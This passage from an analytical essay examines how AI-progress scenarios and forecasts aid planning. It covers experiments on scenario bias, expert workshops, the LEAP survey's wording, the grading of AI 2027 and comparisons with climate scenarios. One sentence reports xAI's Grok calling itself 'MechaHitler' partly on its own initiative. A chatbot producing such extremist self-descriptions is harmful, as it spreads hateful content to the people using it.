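People use scenarios to make plans, so the effect of scenarios on decisions matters more than their effect on confidence. The remaining student experiment, by Meissner and Wulf (2013), suggests a benefit. As Phadnis and colleagues summarise it, using scenarios reduced framing bias and led people to rate their own decisions more highly. Framing bias occurs when people choose differently because the same result is described in another way, such as a 10% death rate instead of a 90% survival rate. The reduction in bias is useful evidence, but the ratings are weaker evidence because people can be pleased with a bad decision.

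Company results are also hard to interpret. A 2001 field study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to do scenario planning.

Phadnis and colleagues studied real planning workshops at an American state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. The agencies invited experts from business, government and other organisations to judge investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The experts answered a questionnaire a few days before the workshop. They then worked in groups on one scenario each, with the experts from each type of organisation assigned to groups at random. Finally, they discussed the results for all the scenarios together.

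At the port, experts changed 69% of their judgements after considering all the scenarios, either reversing a recommendation or becoming more or less sure of it. Average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%, because the gains and losses cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at the average would have missed the scenarios' effect.

Experts who worked with a single scenario tended to shift their opinions in line with it. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of all changes. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall.

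At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of funding 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of their recommendations that went to the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This shift is the most encouraging result for users of AI scenarios, because a plan that can change is often worth more than one that fits a single future, as in the benefits agency example.

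The study can't show that the scenarios caused these changes. It had no control group, because the agencies wanted to use every expert's advice, and a day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have changed people's minds even without scenarios. The experts' own votes also determined which investments counted as useful in a scenario, so a group that came to support a new rail line for any reason would have produced much the same pattern. The statistical test for flexibility treats 351 recommendations as independent, although each expert made 13 of them, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Nobody yet knows whether the flexible choices were better, since the investments have to serve for 30 years.

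### How far the results apply to AI

None of these experiments used scenarios about AI. The conjunction rule holds for any subject, so a reader who thinks Take-Off is more likely than AI outperforming experts by 2030 has made a mistake, even if Take-Off happens. The size of the effect for AI scenarios is much less certain, because Tversky and Kahneman's scenarios were a sentence long, while published AI narratives such as AI 2027 run to many pages. More causal links could make a story more persuasive, but they also give readers more chances to find a step they don't believe.

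Expertise probably offers limited protection against conjunction errors, which both professional forecasters and doctors made. Training in statistics helps when the comparison is obvious. On one version of the Linda question, only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. But readers of a scenario seldom see the detailed story next to a plain statement of its outcome, so they get little chance to use that training.

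The effect on accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on how accurate people's initial judgements were. In Goodwin and colleagues' experiment, the best forecast was no change, and scenarios led people away from it. Recent AI progress has instead been faster than people expected, as with Cotra's forecasts and the OECD's curves. People who expected steady progress might have done better if a vivid account of faster progress had widened their forecast ranges, but the same account could mislead someone who already expected rapid change.

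Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning officials to read Take-Off, all five British scenarios, a plain list of Take-Off's main claims, or nothing, then asking them to estimate probabilities and choose between two plans. Comparing the story with the list would separate the effect of the storytelling from that of the information, which Phadnis and colleagues' workshops could not do. Repeating the questions three months later would show whether the effect lasts long enough to influence a budget.

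## Probabilities and checks against events

GO-Science gives no odds for its scenarios because it distinguishes uncertainty from risk and argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty. It also expects the future to mix several of its scenarios, whereas probabilities that add up to 100% need outcomes that can't overlap. Hobbs and colleagues gave no odds for the OECD's four scenarios either. A single set of odds would have hidden the wide range of outcomes their experts thought plausible.

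The claim about data is too strong. A single measurement in May 2026 ruled out a plateau at twice GPT-5's time horizon. GO-Science also makes its own claims about likelihood. It writes that by 2030 AI systems will "likely operate even more autonomously", and that commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures", even though readers are not supposed to count scenarios.

### The dispute over the climate scenarios

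In 2001, climate researchers disagreed over whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The UN's climate panel had published 40 scenarios of future emissions without calling any of them more likely than the others. Combined with climate models, the scenarios gave a warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that a government needs to know whether 5.8°C is a remote possibility or as likely as not. He argued that if the people who knew the scenarios best wouldn't give probabilities, readers who knew less would make up their own.

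Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century, and its emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. They feared that readers would mistake experts' probability estimates for knowledge and dismiss the uncertainty.

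When readers supply their own odds, the results can depend on how the scenarios are divided. Someone who treated all five British scenarios in the 2023 set as equally likely would have put the chance of AI systems pursuing unintended goals at 40%, because two of the scenarios were about that danger. After GO-Science merged those two, the same reader would say 20%, although the merger had no bearing on how AI systems behave. The probabilities that Tetlock's experts gave after a scenario exercise added up to more than 100%, which suggests that careful readers also have trouble assigning odds.

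Grübler and Nakićenović were right that people would trust official odds too much, but a planner often needs only a rough figure. The benefits agency in the earlier example had to know whether fast progress was more or less than about 23% likely. A published range of expert opinion could have answered that question without implying false precision.

### Joining scenarios to questions

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). Planners write scenarios as usual and then list short-term questions whose answers would point towards one scenario or another. Forecasters give probabilities for the answers, and these forecasts can be checked against what happens within months or a few years.

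The arithmetic is Bayes' rule:

new odds of scenario 1 against scenario 2 = old odds × P(answer in scenario 1) / P(answer in scenario 2)

An event helps readers choose between two scenarios only if it is more likely in one than in the other, however well forecasters can predict it. For example, the probability that an open-weight model will come within three months of the best closed model by the end of 2027 might be 0.8 in Open Frontier and 0.2 in Transformation Economy (invented figures). If this happens, it multiplies the odds of Open Frontier against Transformation Economy by four. Two officials who started with different odds can still agree on that factor. The OECD's curves are hard to tell apart in this way in their first year, when the three that keep moving are almost identical.

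The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried something similar in a workshop on four AI scenarios set in 2030. About 20 people took part, and on average five or six answered each question. The organisers warned that the forecasts had only "low to moderate resilience", meaning that a little new information could change them a lot.

A common argument for scenarios is that forecasts about AI are poor. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, makes this argument about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. According to one analysis, forecasts in a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, although an analysis of different AI questions was more favorable. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events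 have happened, but there are no past transitions to very powerful AI to count.

Katzke wants researchers to test strategies across several futures, including combinations of them. People might prefer advanced AI to arrive in 20 years instead of five, and to be easy to make safe. But if it does turn out to be easy to make safe, they might want it sooner. An analyst who looked at timing and safety separately would miss that one preference depends on the other.

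Katzke concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone has to judge which scenarios are likelier. He also describes a team that started with over 15 million combinations and used expert forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios. He points out that those four predict the future only as well as the forecasts behind them. Scenario planning therefore can't make up for bad forecasts, but it can show which forecasts are worth improving.

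### A survey question with three readings

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated how likely each scenario was. On average, the experts gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

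Murphy and colleagues first presented these as probabilities, but the question had not asked for any. It asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. (LEAP is the panel's acronym.) The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through why the difference matters. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is

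0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36,

so the right answer to the question is 36%, well above the expert's own probability. Nobody knows how many panellists did this calculation. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and titotal suspects many others did too. The institute corrected the report in December 2025.

The question was worded oddly so that forecasts could be scored. In 2030, people may disagree about which scenario came true, but researchers can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them best. A plain question about probability is easier to understand but much harder to score. Given that tradeoff, titotal's proposal to ask both questions seems right.

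Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the slow scenario isn't slow. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected slower progress still had to pick one of the three scenarios. One of the survey's designers replied that the wording "best matching" covers slower futures too, that more scenarios would have made the survey harder to answer, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

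Both of them may be right about the panellists, so the 28% is hard to use. It combines the views of people who expected AI to stall with those of people who expected dishwasher robots. Because Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, a reader could easily mistake the 28% for the probability of a scenario like the OECD's Progress Stalls.

Wording can matter even more for remote possibilities. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with lightning strikes and similar events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million.

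### What economists expect in each scenario

In a later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used three similar scenarios and asked people how likely each one was to be the closest match in 2030. They then asked for economic forecasts that assumed each scenario in turn. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary (2026). They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

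The table gives the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts for the share of American adults in work or looking for it. That share was 62.6% in 2025. The median forecasts come from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
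| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

Assigning probabilities to scenarios makes it possible to check whether forecasts are consistent. A person's overall forecast should equal the average of their forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Here the weighted average is 57.6%. When Karger and colleagues asked economists for an overall forecast, without assuming any scenario, the median was 58%. The two figures are close, and medians would not have to match exactly even if every economist's forecasts were consistent.

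In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, yet the economists' median forecast for growth by 2050 was 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% overall. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the AI specialists expected 5.3%. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, growth reaches 18% a year. The economists' 80% range went up to only 7%, so either they doubt that such a model describes a real economy or they didn't answer as if the scenario were true. Some gave reasons for doubt, such as slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

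The economists disagreed much more about the effects of AI than about its progress. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the institute's finding that only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts lay between scenarios. In the labour forecasts, the medians for slow and rapid progress differ by 4.2 percentage points, while the economists' 80% range within the rapid scenario alone runs from 45.5% to 61%, a span of 15.5 points. This makes a scenario set less useful if, like the OECD's, it varies little except AI capability. On this evidence, a labour ministry that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still know little about employment in 2050.

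Karger and colleagues also asked what particular policies would do. In the rapid scenario, economists expected a retraining programme to raise participation by one percentage point by 2030, or about 2.8 million people. Nearly 72% of them supported such a programme, but they gave it only a 10% chance of happening. An analyst comparing options across scenarios needs figures like the participation estimate, though it is still opinion. It may never be tested, because the economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance of being the closest match.

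### A forecast that events nearly overtook in three weeks

Other forecasts from the panel are easier to check. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was 6 minutes above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'.

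The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters gave even odds by 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take until early 2027 at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts' date therefore implies a sharp slowdown. Some of them may have expected one, but many had probably just not caught up with the trend.

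Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that later occurred on four AI benchmarks, and subject experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

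Raising every forecast would be a mistake, because some were already too high. In the same tournament, forecasters expected too much of climate technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey on AI benchmarks in which respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the end of 2025. The best result was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' revenues by about half.

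### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is a single detailed scenario rather than a set. In it, AI takes over all the programming at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, which is known as the conjunction problem. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said he thought specific guesses were worth making even when each was unlikely. The timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

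The specific guesses made it possible to grade the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares 15 numerical predictions for 2025 with events and estimates a pace for each. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI's valuation reached that level by October, after six months. A simple calculation, two months divided by six, gives a pace of about a third.

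| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure of about 65% comes from grouping the predictions by subject and then averaging the groups. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The paper uses groups because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it treats as a less direct sign of progress than what AI systems can do. That is a sensible reason, but the weights were chosen after the results were in.

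The result also depended on which forecast was used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their originally published graph, which contained an error. A reader who had relied on the graph would therefore call the scenario too fast, although the authors could fairly say that their model was on track.

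They judged most of the story's descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. They admit that some of these deserve little credit, having already been true at publication. Others were hard to judge, such as the prediction that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would recur only if a user provoked them. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked and partly on its own.

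A new forecast extends the story's timeline to match the grade. Counting from April 2025, the story reaches the start of 2027 after about 21 months and the end of that year after about 33. At 65% of that pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecast then allows for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moves the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

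Later revisions moved the forecasts earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after he and Lifland added results from new models and switched to METR's larger collection of tasks. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly further.

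One of the weakest results for 2025, AI's contribution to AI research, has also improved. It was originally marked as behind pace. The scenario has AI speeding up this research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, and METR found a speed-up of about the same size at Anthropic. The two measures differ, but the prediction looks much better than it did in January.

The time-horizon prediction for 2026 is far more demanding. The central run of the original model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. The horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so it would have to double more than five times in under eight months. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, so METR might not be able to confirm the prediction even if it came true.

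### The dispute over the model

The dates in *AI 2027* drew on a model from *Timelines Forecast*, in which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would outperform the best human programmers. They assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies, and no serious supply chain disruption. Any of these events would delay the date, so readers who took the forecast as unconditional would expect such AI too early.

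titotal, who had also criticised the expert survey, attacked the model in 2025. In one version, the time horizon follows the same rule as in the OECD's fast scenario. It becomes infinite at almost the same date wherever it starts, so measurements of today's systems hardly affect the answer. titotal thought the evidence for such a curve was weak. He also objected that the authors had used their own judgement for the date when AI would reach the top score on the research benchmark RE-Bench, when they had a fitted curve that would have supplied one.

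Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. He accepted that the model was imperfect but called it the "least bad" available. He revised it in response to feedback, which moved his dates somewhat later. The group replaced the model in December 2025.

His reply is reasonable for a forecaster who has to name a date, since a critic who offers no better method hasn't shown that the date is wrong, but it doesn't answer the point about sensitivity. If the shape of the curve largely determines the result, readers should treat the date as the authors' judgement and the model as a record of how they reached it. Grading the forecast against events won't settle this for some time either. The authors expect that at the end of 2026 it will still be hard to say with confidence whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

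### What one scenario's grade is worth

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) marks its predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

A single reader graded the 2021 scenario and marked 19 of its 35 predictions correct, with accuracy falling from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. That is a good record for a story written before ChatGPT, but it rests on one person's grading, and there is no rival scenario from 2021 to compare it with. People are also more likely to go back and grade a scenario that has already impressed them.

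A grade like this can show whether a writer understood the direction and speed of events. It can't show whether the scenario deserved the probability its author gave it, because the future happens only once. The economists' figures make this clear. A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score,

score = sum over all scenarios of (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for the scenario that happens and 0 for the others, and a lower score is better. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the three scenarios a third would score 0.67 whatever happened. The economists would score 0.45 if progress were moderate, 0.61 if it were slow and 1.11 if it were rapid. They would do worse than the know-nothing in the rapid case, yet events with a 14% chance happen about one time in seven. Only a record over many questions could separate bad judgement from bad luck, which is another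 argument for breaking scenarios into questions as Scoblic and Tetlock propose.

### The British scenarios after two years

GO-Science's scenarios have no dates or probabilities to check against events, but they still became outdated. By 2026, GO-Science had entirely rewritten the evidence behind the 2023 set. The new version cites METR's 50% horizon, which rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, roughly 180 times as long. Chatbots had become agents that carry out long tasks, capital spending by the largest technology companies had more than doubled in two years, and the American government had shifted its focus from safety towards growth.

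The delay in publication left the scenarios further out of date. The work dated from 2023 but wasn't published until April 2025, when about a fifth of the time to the end of 2030 had passed. Three months before publication, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a system that cost a fraction of what its Western competitors had spent on theirs. GO-Science now says this helped end America's uncontested lead. Readers outside government therefore received new scenarios based on evidence that predated one of the main developments they needed to consider. Outside specialists had also lost almost two years in which they could have challenged the assumptions.

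The five original uncertainties held up better than the evidence. GO-Science reviewed them and concluded that they still captured what mattered most. Besides splitting off labour displacement, it moved limits on computing power and data from access to capability, which they affect more directly. This is modest evidence that the experts of 2023 picked the right things to worry about, though GO-Science was reviewing its own choice of uncertainties.

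A set of scenarios presented only as plausible can still fail. If reality falls outside every scenario, as METR's May reading fell outside the OECD's curves, the range was too narrow or a shared assumption was wrong. A result inside the range earns the writers little credit, because they could have guaranteed it by widening the range. The combinations a team ruled out are a harder test of its set. An arms race without automated AI research would refute the theory that the Centre for Future Generations used to exclude that combination. The Centre also excluded the spread of powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, so if that happened, people who planned with its set would have no scenario for it.

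## What climate scenarios have that AI scenarios lack

The researchers who argued in 2001 about the odds of each emissions path had climate models that could estimate a range of warming for each one. Teams writing AI scenarios have no equivalent models. They can choose a path for computing power, but nobody can calculate from it how capable AI will be, how many firms will use it or what harm will follow.

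### From emissions to warming

Climate scientists work in steps, from emissions to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, then to radiative forcing and finally to temperature.

Carbon is conserved, so the carbon people emit stays in the air unless something absorbs it. Oceans, plants and soils have recently taken up roughly half of it. The rest raises the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which scientists measure in parts per million (ppm).

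*Radiative forcing* is the resulting change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space, in watts per square metre. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the UN, has a simplified formula for carbon dioxide. In the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 it is

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀),

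where C₀ is the old concentration and C the new one. If the concentration doubles, the forcing is 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Because of the logarithm, going from 280 to 560 ppm has the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120.

The constant 5.35 comes from detailed calculations of how radiation passes through the air, and the formula agrees with them to within 5%. Physicists can derive the logarithm from the way carbon dioxide absorbs and emits radiation (Czarnecki, Polvani and Pincus, 2025). Scientists have still revised the numbers. In 1990 the IPCC put the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 4.37, about 18% higher than this formula gives, and a newer formula in Etminan (2016) gives about 10% more forcing than this one at 2,000 ppm.

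The extra energy warms the planet, and a warmer planet sends more energy to space until the two flows balance again. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, include quick adjustments such as changes in clouds and put the forcing from a doubling at 3.93, give or take 0.47. Their best estimate of the eventual warming is 3°C. Together these figures imply that each degree of warming sends about 1.3 more watts per square metre to space:

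eventual warming = 3.93 / 1.3 ≈ 3°C

The simplified formula's 3.7 gives 2.8°C. The likely range for a doubling is 2.5 to 4°C, and the very likely range is 2 to 5°C. Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty.

Anyone can apply the same numbers to a different scenario. If the carbon dioxide concentration rises by half, from 280 to 420 ppm, the forcing is 2.2 watts per square metre, or 58% of that from a doubling. The eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is then about 1.8°C, with a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.9°C.

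### What physics rules out

A doubling of carbon dioxide will warm the planet substantially, whatever governments, companies and voters do. The evidence that Forster and colleagues reviewed, including measured warming and the climates of the distant past, rules out warming of less than 1.5°C. It doesn't rule out more than 5°C, so the upper limit is much less certain. Even so, a scenario in which carbon dioxide doubles and the climate stays the same would not be credible.

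Scientists can also use the conservation of energy to check their work. From the forcing and the planet's response to it, Forster and colleagues calculated that the Earth should have gained about 340 zettajoules of energy by 2018 (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules). Separate measurements, mostly of heat in the oceans, gave 284. The two figures are consistent, given their wide margins of error. A large mismatch would have meant that the scientists had missed something.

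Climate researchers can therefore attach a range of warming to a story about society. They use five such stories, the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), and pair them with levels of forcing. MIT's *Climate Scenarios* gives these ranges for four of them, and says there are no comparable figures for the fifth, which is about inequality:

| Pathway | What happens in society | Forcing in 2100 (W/m²) | Very likely warming by 2100 |
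|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Countries cooperate more and people consume less | 1.9 or 2.6 | 1.0–2.4°C |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Recent trends largely continue | 4.5 | 2.1–3.5°C |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Nationalism and conflict rise, and trade falls | 7.0 | 2.8–4.6°C |
| SSP5, Fossil-fueled Development | The world economy grows fast on fossil fuels | 8.5 | 3.3–5.7°C |

The level of forcing connects two groups who can otherwise work separately. De Pryck and Hulme's *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022) explains that researchers designed the system so that one group could write about population and politics while another ran climate models. A climate modeller can start from a forcing level such as 4.5 watts per square metre. AI researchers have no equivalent number that an economist could take from a computer scientist and use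 to calculate the effect on jobs.

### From computing power to harm

The corresponding chain for AI runs from computing power through training loss, capability and adoption to harm. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts items in its training data, such as the next word in a text.

| Step | What analysts have to go on |
|---|---|
| Computing power to training loss | Scaling laws fitted to past training runs |
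| Training loss to capability | Trends in benchmark scores, but no general formula |
| Capability to adoption | Surveys, trials and expert judgement |
| Adoption to harm | Incident records where they exist, and expert estimates elsewhere |

A scaling law often has the form

loss = E + a / Cᵇ,

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the loss that would remain however much was used, and a and b are constants fitted to past results. Suppose b is 0.05 (an illustrative value). Using 10,000 times as much computing power then removes about 37% of the loss above E. The formula doesn't give the tasks a model with that loss could do.

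Hobbs and colleagues describe scaling laws as consistent trends in past data, "not immutable rules". Theorists have partly explained these trends, but the explanations don't guarantee that further scaling will be useful. Models might keep getting better at predicting their training data without getting better at anything people would pay for.

A model's test scores may be a poor guide to how people will receive it, even when the model has clearly improved. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition for school students, while the older GPT-4o scored 42%. But users who compared the two models' answers on a public ranking site did not prefer GPT-5. Many may never have asked it a hard mathematics question, and some disliked its more formal tone.

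Climate modellers also know that more carbon dioxide warms the planet, whereas AI analysts can't assume that a capable tool makes people more productive. Hobbs and colleagues cite trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which coding assistants raised the rate at which developers completed tasks by 26%. In a different trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20% on work they knew well, although the developers believed the tools had sped them up. Newer tools may do better.

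### Chips, power and training compute

AI's inputs do have physical limits. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this growth could continue until 2030, allowing a training run with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach that level in about six and a half years.

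Such a run might need 6 gigawatts of power. All American data centres together used about 20 gigawatts when the estimate was made, and the whole country averages 477. Power would probably become the tightest constraint, around 2030, and chip production and training data would become limits at about the same time or slightly later. If a scenario has a model trained in 2030 with a million times GPT-4's computing power, it exceeds the estimate a hundredfold, and its writers would need to explain where the power and chips came from.

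The computing power used to train models to reason has an earlier limit. It was growing about tenfold a year, and Hobbs and colleagues expected that growth to slow in 2026 as it approached the total available for training. They also note that the cost of computing power for a leading model grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024, so investors could stop the growth before power ran out.

None of this limits AI capability. Even if a country froze its power supply for AI, capability could keep rising because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a given model five years later with about 1/180 of the computing power.

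More computing power doesn't guarantee a better product either. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's, yet users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. Unlike a given concentration of carbon dioxide, which has the same forcing whoever emitted it, a given amount of computing power can produce very different models.

### Scores without a unit

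A forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre means the same thing in a report from 2011 as in one from 2026. GO-Science, however, scores AI capability relative to what it thinks plausible for 2030, so the meaning of a score changes whenever its expectations do. If it rewrote the scenarios in 2028, a 1 might describe a much more capable system than a 1 does now. Planners also can't tell whether going from 1 to 3 is a bigger change than going from 3 to 5.

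The OECD's scale is usefully tied to human abilities, but it stops at 5. In its "Superintelligence" variant, seven of the nine abilities are scored as ">5". Two officials could think they were planning for the same scenario when one read that score as slightly better than the best experts and the other read it as far beyond them.

Benchmark percentages depend on the choice of questions, though they look more precise. Designers often select tasks that current models fail. HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, used an algorithm to find the wrong answers most likely to fool the best models of the time, so the low starting score was partly a product of the design. Developers can then train their models for the test, and the questions sometimes end up in the training data. A scenario writer who extends the curve of scores may be projecting how quickly developers master one test.

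Time horizons at least have a unit, minutes of human work, but the result depends on which people do the work and which tasks they do.

### No calculated range

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to discount any of their scenarios or variants, which run from a plateau at roughly 2025 capabilities to superintelligence. That is a fair reading of the evidence they had, but nobody calculated either end of this range. Forster and colleagues could give a range of 2 to 5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide because several kinds of evidence limited the answer.

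Without such limits, the range of outcomes in a set of AI scenarios depends on what its writers can imagine and what their reviewers will accept. Nobody knows how much of the possible range the four OECD scenarios cover, so a plan that works in all four may still fail across most of that range.

Teams that need a shorter list of scenarios must exclude some futures by judgement. The Centre for Future Generations dropped scenarios with an arms race but no automated AI research because of a theory about how governments behave. In climate work, the theory that rules out a doubling of carbon dioxide without warming has been tested against measurements and held up.

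### A starting point that moves

Forster and colleagues estimate that rising concentrations of long-lived greenhouse gases added 0.34 watts per square metre of forcing between 2011 and 2019, or about 0.04 a year. If a climate team took two years to write its scenarios, total forcing from those gases would rise less than 3% above the scenarios' starting point. By contrast, METR's 50% time horizon rose about 180-fold in the two years to February 2026.

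An outdated starting point shifts every scenario in a set in the same direction, so readers can't find the error by comparing the scenarios. By May 2026, three months after the OECD's paper came out, a newer model was above all four of the paper's curves.

Teams can reduce this problem by publishing faster or making the starting point a value that users can change, but they can't remove it while the technology changes this much during normal drafting and review.

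### Outcomes chosen by the writers

Climate modellers enter emissions into a model, which calculates the resulting warming. The latest generation of models assessed by Forster and colleagues gave higher average warming than the previous one, and some of the models that projected the most warming fitted past climates and recent warming poorly. Because the modellers had not chosen these results, scientists could learn from the mismatch.

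In most written AI scenarios, the same people choose both the technology and its consequences. In Transformation Economy, for example, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, but no labour-market model produced that figure. A planner can reasonably worry about that outcome, but citing it as evidence that AI at that level of capability leaves half of displaced workers without jobs would be misleading.

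Scenario writers can also choose numbers to fit the plot, as they did with Take-Off's security score and most of the Centre for Future Generations' figures. Korinek and Suh's wage paths are an exception, because equations determine when wages fall. Readers can change the capital stock and see whether wages still collapse.

### Readers who change the outcome

What people read about the climate can change how much carbon dioxide they emit, but not how much heat it traps. In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026), a climate scientist argues that action to cut emissions helped make the worst case implausible. A warning may therefore look like a failed prediction because people acted on it.

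Climate scenarios can also encourage the wrong response. Many pathways to low warming rely on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technologies that don't yet exist at scale. De Pryck and Hulme's book reports criticism that these technologies appear so often that they seem inescapable, which makes slow emissions cuts easier to defend.

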